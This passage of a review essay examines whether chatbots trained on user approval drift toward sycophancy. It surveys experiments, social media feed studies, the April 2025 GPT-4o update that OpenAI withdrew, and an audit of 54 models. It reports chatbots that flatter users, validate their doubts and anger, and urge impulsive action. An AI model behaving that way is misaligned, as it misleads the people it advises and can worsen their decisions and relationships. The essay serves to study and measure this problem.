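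This counts against the idea that flattery makes people steadily surer of themselves, but the experiment wasn't designed to follow one quarrel through many conversations. The chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so it could not build on what it had said before, and its instructions stayed the same throughout. The team did find that the sycophantic version's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice, but nothing in the setup would have made that advice worse over time, because the chatbot did not learn from its users.

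In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. This fits the possibility, raised earlier, that criticism caused part of the large effects Cheng and colleagues found, although the two projects' questions differed.

### How much flattery people choose

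In the fifth experiment by Ibrahim's team, 500 people had a short exchange with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

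This seems to conflict with *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one. But the neutral version in the choice experiment was less validating than an ordinary chatbot, because the team had removed the validation from ordinary replies. Both results could be true if approval levels off at about the amount of flattery in current chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann say that their result doesn't show that people dislike sycophancy as such. Their participants also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for it again. Since extra sycophancy had slightly reduced demand, the newer model's appeal probably came from something other than sycophancy.

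Neither result reveals whether the taste for flattery changes with use, because each experiment measured people's choices in a single sitting.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

First impressions of a chatbot can be a poor guide to how people will feel about it later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotion or claiming experiences of its own. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern that they added to the model's internal activity to strengthen this behaviour or subtracted to weaken it.

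In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the more formal ones. By the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to four points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the formal ones more engaging. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

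Yet at the end of the month, users of the friendly versions were also about six points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future than users of the formal versions, after adjusting for their initial inclination. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation each, and the friendly versions made no significant difference to this inclination a month later. Repeated use therefore seems to have caused a preference shift, which is the kind of change the third premise requires. However, the experiment doesn't show that people come to want more agreement, because a chatbot can joke and claim feelings while telling users that they are wrong.

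The chatbot was most appealing when it was moderately relationship-seeking, at a setting of 0.5, and less popular at the strongest setting of 1. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a setting of about 0.28. If so, training on approval could still make chatbots friendlier than they were then, even if people already had as much flattery as they wanted.

The experiments conflict on whether people feel better understood the more they use a chatbot. Ibrahim's team found that this feeling rose over three weeks, but Kirk and colleagues found that it fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. The two projects differed in country, model, topics and exact questions, and it isn't clear which of these matters.

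### What people do with the advice

Bad advice does more damage if people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people do. They asked 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice reported following it, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

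More than 60% of people followed advice that the researchers' automated graders had rated as high-stakes, and people were not noticeably more careful when the stakes were higher. When the chatbot had personal details about the user, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Personal details may have made the advice more suitable or simply more persuasive. An overall measure of sycophancy did not predict whether people followed the advice, but a later exploratory analysis linked flattery in particular to following it more often.

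People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, and by the follow-up their well-being was no different from that of people who had chatted about hobbies. People who followed the advice they received reported greater improvements, whether the advice was about a personal problem or hobbies. Those who act on advice may already be more motivated, or more willing to report good results.

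Luettgau and colleagues measured people repeatedly but gave them only one conversation. Their results show that one conversation can affect what people say they do weeks later, and that effects on mood can fade. The study can't show what further conversations would add, and it relies on people's own reports of whether they followed the advice.

### Memory and profiles over several days

Personalisation needs testing over time because a chatbot with a memory should accumulate more information about its user each week. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 participants talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long survey in another, and no personal information in the third.

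In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate with or without personalisation, so repeated use was probably the cause. People also became more willing to act on the chatbot's advice. After the first session, those with a personalised chatbot were less willing than those without one, though the survey group later partly caught up. Memory can't explain this initial difference, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise may have been responsible.

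Memory did affect how much people revealed. The number of personal details they shared rose from day to day in every group, and fastest in the memory group. This is a small feedback loop, because people give a chatbot more to remember when it remembers what they have already said. If stored details make a chatbot more agreeable, as they did for several models in the experiments on profiles, this loop could slowly increase flattery. Akbulut and colleagues did not test that. They found that people's ratings of how appropriate the replies were stayed level, but users' ratings are a weak measure of the quality of advice.

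The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also gave some people a chatbot with a memory. They clearly noticed the memory, but it did not affect how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. It did make them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend than a tool.

Smaller field studies show why users' approval is not a reliable measure of good advice. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) studied a stress-management chatbot that had data from a wearable ring for some users. Only those users praised its memory or use of data, but one of them complained that it had called their sleep bad after the ring had given it a high score. For 14 days, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of a companion chatbot that had a memory. Its helpfulness ratings rose slightly, while users wrote about 4% less per message each day. They may have learned to use the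 chatbot efficiently, or they may have been giving it less information.

### A small bias that people and a machine amplified

Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closer to testing a full feedback loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. First, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

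The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The program amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them were "more sad", a program predicting them would be right most often by always saying "more sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers of this kind, it did that. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same slight bias, it copied the bias without increasing it.

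Finally, 50 new people judged faces alongside the biased program. On their own, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the program, they answered first, then saw the program's answer and could change theirs. Over 300 rounds, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time. The figure was 50.7% in the first block of rounds and 61.4% in the last, so an experiment with only one block would have shown almost no effect.

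The same procedure with people in place of the program produced no such drift. People who had learned from the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, much like that group, and the people who then worked with them stayed close to their own starting point. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the program but only 11% of disagreements with a person. What people were told about the program also mattered. When the researchers said it was a person, bias still grew, but only to 55.3% in the last block.

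A machine can also improve people's judgement. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, while a biased one made them more biased. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both algorithms had influenced them equally. If the same is true of advice, asking users whether a chatbot has changed their views won't reveal much.

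The experiment by Glickman and Sharot supports the idea that a slight human bias can grow by passing through a machine. Personal advice resembles their task in that people often disagree about what good advice is, and inconsistent answers led the program to exaggerate the bias. But the program was trained to predict judgements rather than to win approval, and nothing in its training encouraged it to tell different people different things. The loop also ran only once. The researchers did not retrain the program on the second group's more biased answers, and it had learned from a different group than the one it influenced.

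### A trial of the whole loop

None of these experiments let an adviser keep learning from the same users while measuring the quality of its advice, and we know of no other that did. Researchers could extend the two-group test outlined earlier by randomly assigning people to one of five groups for at least several months:

| Group | What the adviser learns from | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
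| No adviser | – | Shows how people change anyway |
| Fixed adviser | Nothing | Shows the effect of repeated advice |
| Fixed adviser with memory | Notes on each user | Shows the effect of a growing profile |
| Adviser retrained on approval | Its users' pooled ratings | Shows the effect of learning from approval |
| Adviser retrained on quality | Scores from independent judges | Shows whether retraining alone changes advice |

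The memory group needs its own quality checks because a flattering note saved in memory can affect later advice on other subjects. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), which tests AI agents that update their own memory, reports that once an agent has rewritten a user's claim as guidance, it reuses that guidance even on unrelated subjects.

Every month, the researchers would save a copy of each adviser, along with its notes on users, and ask it the same questions. Some questions would have known answers, and others would describe the same quarrel twice, with the user leaning the opposite way the second time. Judges who didn't know which adviser had written a reply, or in which month, would assess its accuracy, the range of considerations it covered and how far it depended on the user's leaning. If the adviser retrained on approval did worse each month relative to the fixed one,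 its advice would be drifting.

To find out whether the users had changed too, the researchers could ask newcomers to judge both advisers' answers at the end. Suppose newcomers approve of 60% of the original adviser's answers and 70% of the retrained adviser's, while the retrained adviser's long-term users approve of 60% and 85%. The ten-point difference among newcomers suggests that retraining fitted the adviser to a taste people already had. The extra 15 points among long-term users suggest that using the adviser changed their taste, as long as people who spent the same months with the fixed adviser showed no similar change. The researchers would also have to include people who had stopped using the adviser. Otherwise, long-term users might seem keener on flattery only because those who liked it less had left.

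The trial should record what people do as well as what they think of the advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) showed why in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Their participants decided how to divide a £97 prize they might win between themselves and a charity, after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. The chatbot affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%, and people trusted the chatbot much more. But average donations were £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the trial, researchers could follow up on advice about a family quarrel by asking both sides months later whether they were still in contact.

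A trial on this scale looks feasible. Kirk and colleagues collected about 37,500 ratings on each of their main questions in four weeks, so a group a fifth of the size could supply about 7,500 a month. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to change an adviser noticeably, and the trial would need many rounds of retraining to show whether the advice keeps getting worse or eventually levels off. It would also need enough people to study unusual reactions, which an average would hide. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 23% of participants showed signs of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.

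The researchers would knowingly be giving people advice that might get worse, so they would need to limit harm. Luettgau and colleagues used a program that checked every message and replaced harmful ones before anyone read them. Only 0.09% of messages in their trial were potentially harmful, but an adviser trained on approval might produce more. The judges would have to assess the original messages as well as the replacements, because an effective filter could otherwise hide the drift that the trial was meant to detect.

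## Field studies of social media feeds

Nobody has run a trial like that on an adviser, but social media companies have tuned their feeds for engagement for years, and researchers have tested the effects on real users. If these feeds showed people mostly opinions like their own and made their views more extreme, we would have some reason to expect the same from advisers that learn from approval.

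Critics of social media feeds usually claim that ranking posts by engagement shows people things they say they don't want, narrows what they see, and changes what they think. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Field studies offer the most support for the first and the least for the third.

### Clicks and considered preferences

In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting how each user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gave people what they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten latest posts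 from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The chronological posts provide a baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts however the company ranks them, so only the difference between the chronological and ranked posts is due to the ranking.

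The posts picked by Twitter's ranking algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24). They also left people with a slightly worse opinion of their political opponents. Overall, people wanted to see the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political posts less (by 0.18). In Twitter's own tests, the ranking had increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted overall, but a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

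*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an economic explanation for such gaps. In its model, people click both on impulse and from judgement, but the company sees only the clicks.

Suppose a woman opens an app to watch one video, which is worth 5 points to her. Each further video subtracts 1 point, because she would rather be asleep. After every video, there is some chance that she watches another on impulse.

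| Chance that impulse carries her on | Average videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 points |
| 80% | 5 | 1 point |
| 90% | 10 | −4 points |

A company that measures success by the number of videos watched will think it is doing better as it moves down this table. But once a visit leaves her worse off, she has a reason to delete the app, and her viewing drops to zero. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues produces both patterns: long sessions that give people very little, and engagement that climbs steadily until users suddenly quit. She might also watch more because the company made the videos better, and be glad she did, so the number of videos alone doesn't show whether she is better off.

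Approval signals for an adviser are ambiguous in the same way. The woman who quarrelled with her brother might tap thumbs-up because she is relieved to be told she was right, or because she has thought about the advice and considers it sound. A return visit is probably even harder to interpret.

#### Ranking by what people say they want

One obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each participant said they most wanted to see. Posts in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger and less political hostility than those in Twitter's ranking, and were less partisan.

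However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping posts that attacked the reader's own side. Posts that attacked the other side stayed about as common, and the feed contained fewer posts from political opponents. People apparently wanted less hostility only when it was aimed at their own side. A feed based on their considered wishes could therefore be more one-sided than one based on their clicks.

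The pool of twenty posts was very small, and Twitter's ranking had supplied about half of them. People might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between posts a person wanted equally by favouring those without hostility, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility in the feed without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

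Replacing an AI adviser's in-the-moment ratings with surveys that ask for careful thought should remove some of the flattery that appeals to users' impulses. But a user might think carefully and still say she wants an adviser who takes her side.

### Whether feeds narrowed what people saw

The best figures on filter bubbles come from Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what adult US users saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. The rest came from sources in between.

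Extreme bubbles were less common. About 21% of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and the share was almost the same among daily Facebook users. Still, with 231 million Americans on Facebook each month, 21% is nearly 50 million people. This is much milder than what happened in the simulations where a recommender ended up showing a user the same few items, though real users also have friends who keep posting new things.

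We can't tell from these figures how much of the narrowing came from Facebook's ranking, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the ranking directly in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* by giving some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 election. On Facebook, these users saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the ranking had been narrowing their feeds to some extent. They also saw fewer uncivil posts there. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggests the usual ranking had been filtering out some of both.

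In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the posts that the same people saw in X's ranked and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. The ranked feed showed Democrats slightly more from the other side, with conservative posts making up 9.3% of political posts, compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed. But it also gave people in both parties more posts from activists on their own side. Whether the ranking narrowed what people saw depends on whether we look at political balance or at the kind of source.

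### Whether feeds changed what people thought

Several teams have randomly assigned people to altered feeds and then asked about their politics. Besides the experiments on chronological feeds, Nyhan and colleagues showed some Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources. Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and varied how one-sided its recommendations were (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five new rankings across Facebook, Reddit and X, including one that favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

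Many of these experiments measured *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers often ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees and take the difference.

| Experiment | Participants and length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months | Ranked to chronological | None detected |
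| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 3 months | Share from like-minded sources cut from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 people, one short session | More one-sided video recommendations | No detectable polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking off | 3,759 X users, 7 weeks | Ranked to chronological | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on | 1,206 X users, 7 weeks | Chronological to ranked | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, no change in affective polarization |
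| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 10 days | Hostile posts moved up or down | Affective polarization changed, by about 2 degrees when hostile posts moved down |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms, 6 months | Five new rankings | Affective polarization fell by 1.5 degrees |

The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is the most direct test of whether seeing mostly like-minded posts hardens opinions. It cut the number of like-minded posts a typical participant saw from 143 a day to 92. Posts from the opposing side replaced some of these, but posts from sources in between replaced more. People also became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts that remained, as though to compensate. None of the eight main attitudes changed measurably. The sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a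 lack of participants doesn't explain the null result.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing a feedback loop, because each choice affected what people could watch next. Participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose from four recommendations at a time, watching up to five videos in all, according to an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023). A slanted system mostly recommended videos with the same outlook as the last one, while a balanced system offered both sides equally. The type of system affected what people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their opinions. However, they watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 version that the design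 can't rule out effects from long exposure or on especially susceptible people.

### Objections to the null results

#### Years of earlier use

Three months is long for an experiment, but most people have used Facebook for much longer. If a feed had already shaped someone's opinions, changing it in September might not undo that by December. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they found no difference between long-standing users and newer ones.

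The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives the objection more support. At the start, 76% of their participants used X's ranked feed and the rest used the chronological one. The team then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds. Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on political views, as on Facebook, but turning it on changed some of them. For example, people who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

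The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. Those who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. As a result, even a chronological feed would have shown them a share of conservative posts about nine percentage points higher than it showed people who had never switched. A ranked feed can therefore keep influencing people after they turn it off, and an experiment that only turns it off will miss that influence.

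However, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average than typical users, and they used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences but can't rule out others, such as a stronger wish for control.

Opinions moved in a conservative direction, mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, so the ranking did not push everyone further towards their own side. If the feed had flattered users' existing views, Democrats should have become more liberal. The result looks more like persuasion by the posts that X happened to promote.

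#### Everyone else's feed stays the same

An experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people, but politicians and commentators keep writing for the millions whose feeds haven't changed. If engagement ranking rewards angry posts, people will write more of them, and these will reach chronological feeds too. Experiments on individual users can't measure this overall increase in angry posts, because both groups use the same platform. Milli et al. and Stray et al. both make this point.

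Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. But people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, the news and a way to pass the time, so we can't attribute the change to how Facebook ranks posts.

#### Too little politics

Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also hear about politics from television and friends, so removing some like-minded posts may have been too small a change to matter. Nyhan and colleagues add that seeing more like-minded content might harden people's opinions even if seeing less doesn't soften them. They tested only a reduction, for ethical reasons.

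The experiments that targeted hostile or constructive posts did find small effects. Stray and colleagues report a fall of 1.5 degrees, which equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States but only 0.027 standard deviations on their combined measure of polarization. Treated users felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. These results show that the content of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that ranking by engagement caused the hostility, because the researchers compared it with rankings they had designed to reduce hostility.

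With the new rankings, people spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook but about 20 seconds more on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the ranking that added news and the one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. The news ranking was also one of the two that clearly reduced polarization on their own. An adviser that brings up the other side of a quarrel could likewise help people while giving them a less enjoyable experience.

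### What carries over to advisers

The gap between clicks and considered preferences probably carries over to AI advisers, because it comes from people rather than from feeds. An adviser trained on quick reactions is likely to learn some impulses that users would disown. The surveys by Milli and colleagues suggest that it would also learn some biases that users endorse.

The null results on attitudes are harder to apply to AI advisers. They are a reason to doubt that agreeable content automatically makes people more extreme, and to be wary of assuming that advisers will have an effect that researchers have had trouble finding in feeds. But they mostly concern loyalty to a political party, which changes slowly. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on current events changed even though feelings about parties did not. The woman's opinion of a week-old quarrel is probably easier to change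 than either.

A chatbot's answer is also a more concentrated influence than a feed. Politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and political posts compete for attention with holiday photographs and each other. When the woman asks a chatbot about her brother, the whole reply is about her problem, and she may not be discussing it with anyone else.

She may also trust the reply more than a post in her feed. A feed mixes posts from friends, strangers and politicians, many of whom obviously take sides, and the posts seldom tell her what to do about her own brother. A chatbot gives a single answer to someone who has asked for an opinion. In the British trial described earlier, about three-quarters of the people who sought personal advice from a chatbot later said they had followed it.

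A chatbot's memory probably has a lasting effect similar to that of followed accounts. If a chatbot has stored the fact that the woman values firm boundaries, it may keep favouring her side after the company changes how it trains the model. She may also keep the opinions that earlier answers helped her form. A trial that moved long-standing users from a flattering adviser to a franker one might therefore show no effect, even if the flattery had changed them. Researchers would learn more by assigning people who are new to chatbots to one adviser or the other.

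On social media, commentators adapt their posts to the ranking. A chatbot writes its own replies, so it has no equivalent of these commentators, but retraining can have a similar effect. If a company trains its chatbot on approval from all users, one group's preference for agreement can change the answers another group receives. An experiment that gives a few thousand people a fixed chatbot will miss this effect, just as experiments on individual feeds miss changes to the whole platform.

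Some remedies used on feeds are also harder to apply to an AI adviser, because the adviser composes its own replies. Facebook could reduce like-minded content by demoting posts from friends and pages whose political leaning it had already estimated. A one-sided reply from an adviser has no separate source to demote, so the developer would have to judge the reply itself.

Finally, outsiders can audit a feed more easily than an adviser. Milli and colleagues needed only a browser extension and willing users to collect what Twitter showed people, and they could compare it with the latest posts from the same accounts. Chatbot answers have no equivalent chronological baseline. Researchers can describe a quarrel to a chatbot from both sides and compare the replies, but a new account lacks the memories that may have shaped the chatbot's answers to a particular user. Users could donate their conversations,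 as the students in an earlier experiment did, but researchers would also need the model's answers without the stored profile. Getting those answers from a commercial chatbot usually requires the company's help.

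## Observations of chatbots in public use

Outsiders can't easily audit chatbots, so most of the evidence from public use comes from incidents that companies had to explain, audits of many models at once, and companies' analyses of their own records. The best-documented incident is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

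OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one updated model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update combined changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

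OpenAI gives no figures, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so training now favours flattery even though users' tastes have not changed.

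The finished update then went through several checks. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally produced good results, as did a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the checks measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable figures, despite the unease of a few testers.

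The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** The company concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT reads before every conversation, to limit the damage.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

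OpenAI admitted that the model had not only praised people excessively but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A woman who consulted it about an angry message from her brother could have ended up in a much worse quarrel with him.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose between several personalities. In its second account, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems of personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial users liked the new version. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that they saw no easy fix and considered flattery a problem for the whole industry.

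### What employees said about the decision

Later reporting suggests that the company had a clearer warning than its own accounts imply. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. From many candidate versions of the update, the company chose the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH, and four employees said that users were also more likely to return to it daily. Choosing a version partly for these reasons is the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues simulated.

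The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion happened outside that testing, but they leave different impressions of how much the company knew.

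The withdrawal only partly corrected the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic.

### What the episode supports

The trial users' response fits the first premise, that people approve more of advice that agrees with them. However, the update changed several things at once, so the trial users may have liked HH for other reasons, such as its better memory.

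The complaints after the release can be consistent with the trial. If 60 users in 100 preferred the new version and 40 preferred the old one, including ten who couldn't stand the new one, the trial would count the new version as a success. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a tenth of them would be 50 million people with a reason to complain. Users may also tire of praise. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging over a month.

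OpenAI's diagnosis supports the second premise, that the system learns to produce what users approve. The diagnosis carries more weight than an outsider's would because the company could inspect its own training. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings.

The episode was too short to test the third premise, that agreeable advice changes what users want.

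The episode counts most clearly against the fourth claim, that nothing outside the loop corrects it. Public complaints and the developer's own monitoring ended the update within days. They probably worked quickly because the change was sudden and conspicuous. When one user jokingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". If the drift were slow, people would have no noticeably different recent version to compare with the current one. The GG version was milder than HH and stayed in use.

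Some users came to serious harm during that spring and summer. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how common such crises were or how often the chatbot caused them, but they show why a company can't judge an update by its effect on the average user.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

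In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, whose responses validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Many users protested. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o within 24 hours.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. ITPro points out that Altman had earlier promised "plenty of notice". The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users tried to build their own versions of the model, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

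The protesters gave varied reasons, so these protests are not proof that people had become dependent on flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users complained that OpenAI had disrupted work they had carefully built around the model's behaviour. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. About 15% concerned people's own experiences with GPT-4o, and 11% concerned the campaign itself. In comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user described having "cried all morning" over a lost bond, while an English speaker thought the new model reasoned badly.

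Users who missed GPT-4o's manner may have missed its warmth rather than its agreement with them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called its successors "cold" and "robotic". We also can't tell from users' protests whether GPT-4o had changed their tastes, because people who had always liked a warm chatbot would have protested too.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure understates the model's appeal, because after August most people would have had to pay for it. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% would still be hundreds of thousands of people.

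User complaints led the same company to make its chatbot less flattering in April and to bring back a more flattering one in August. Public pressure therefore corrects whatever the most vocal users dislike, whether or not it is bad advice.

### An audit of 54 models

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether chatbots across companies are becoming more flattering. They sent 54 other models the 60 ready-made opening messages from their experiment on people's choices, one for each of the two possible leanings in each of the 30 tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then counted how many considerations in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

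All 54 models gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, agreed with users more than they disagreed, and flattered more than they criticised. However, 35 of the 54 were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less one-sided than the version instructed to build up people's confidence.

The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Among models released since 2024, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found a small upward trend that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). If that trend continued linearly, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic version. The measures of agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either.

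This is evidence against a rapid, industry-wide shift toward flattery, but the audit could have missed some kinds of drift. It used fresh conversations with no memory of the user, so it couldn't detect advice that becomes more agreeable as a stored profile grows. It also recorded only the first reply, so it would miss models that start agreeing with the user after a long argument.

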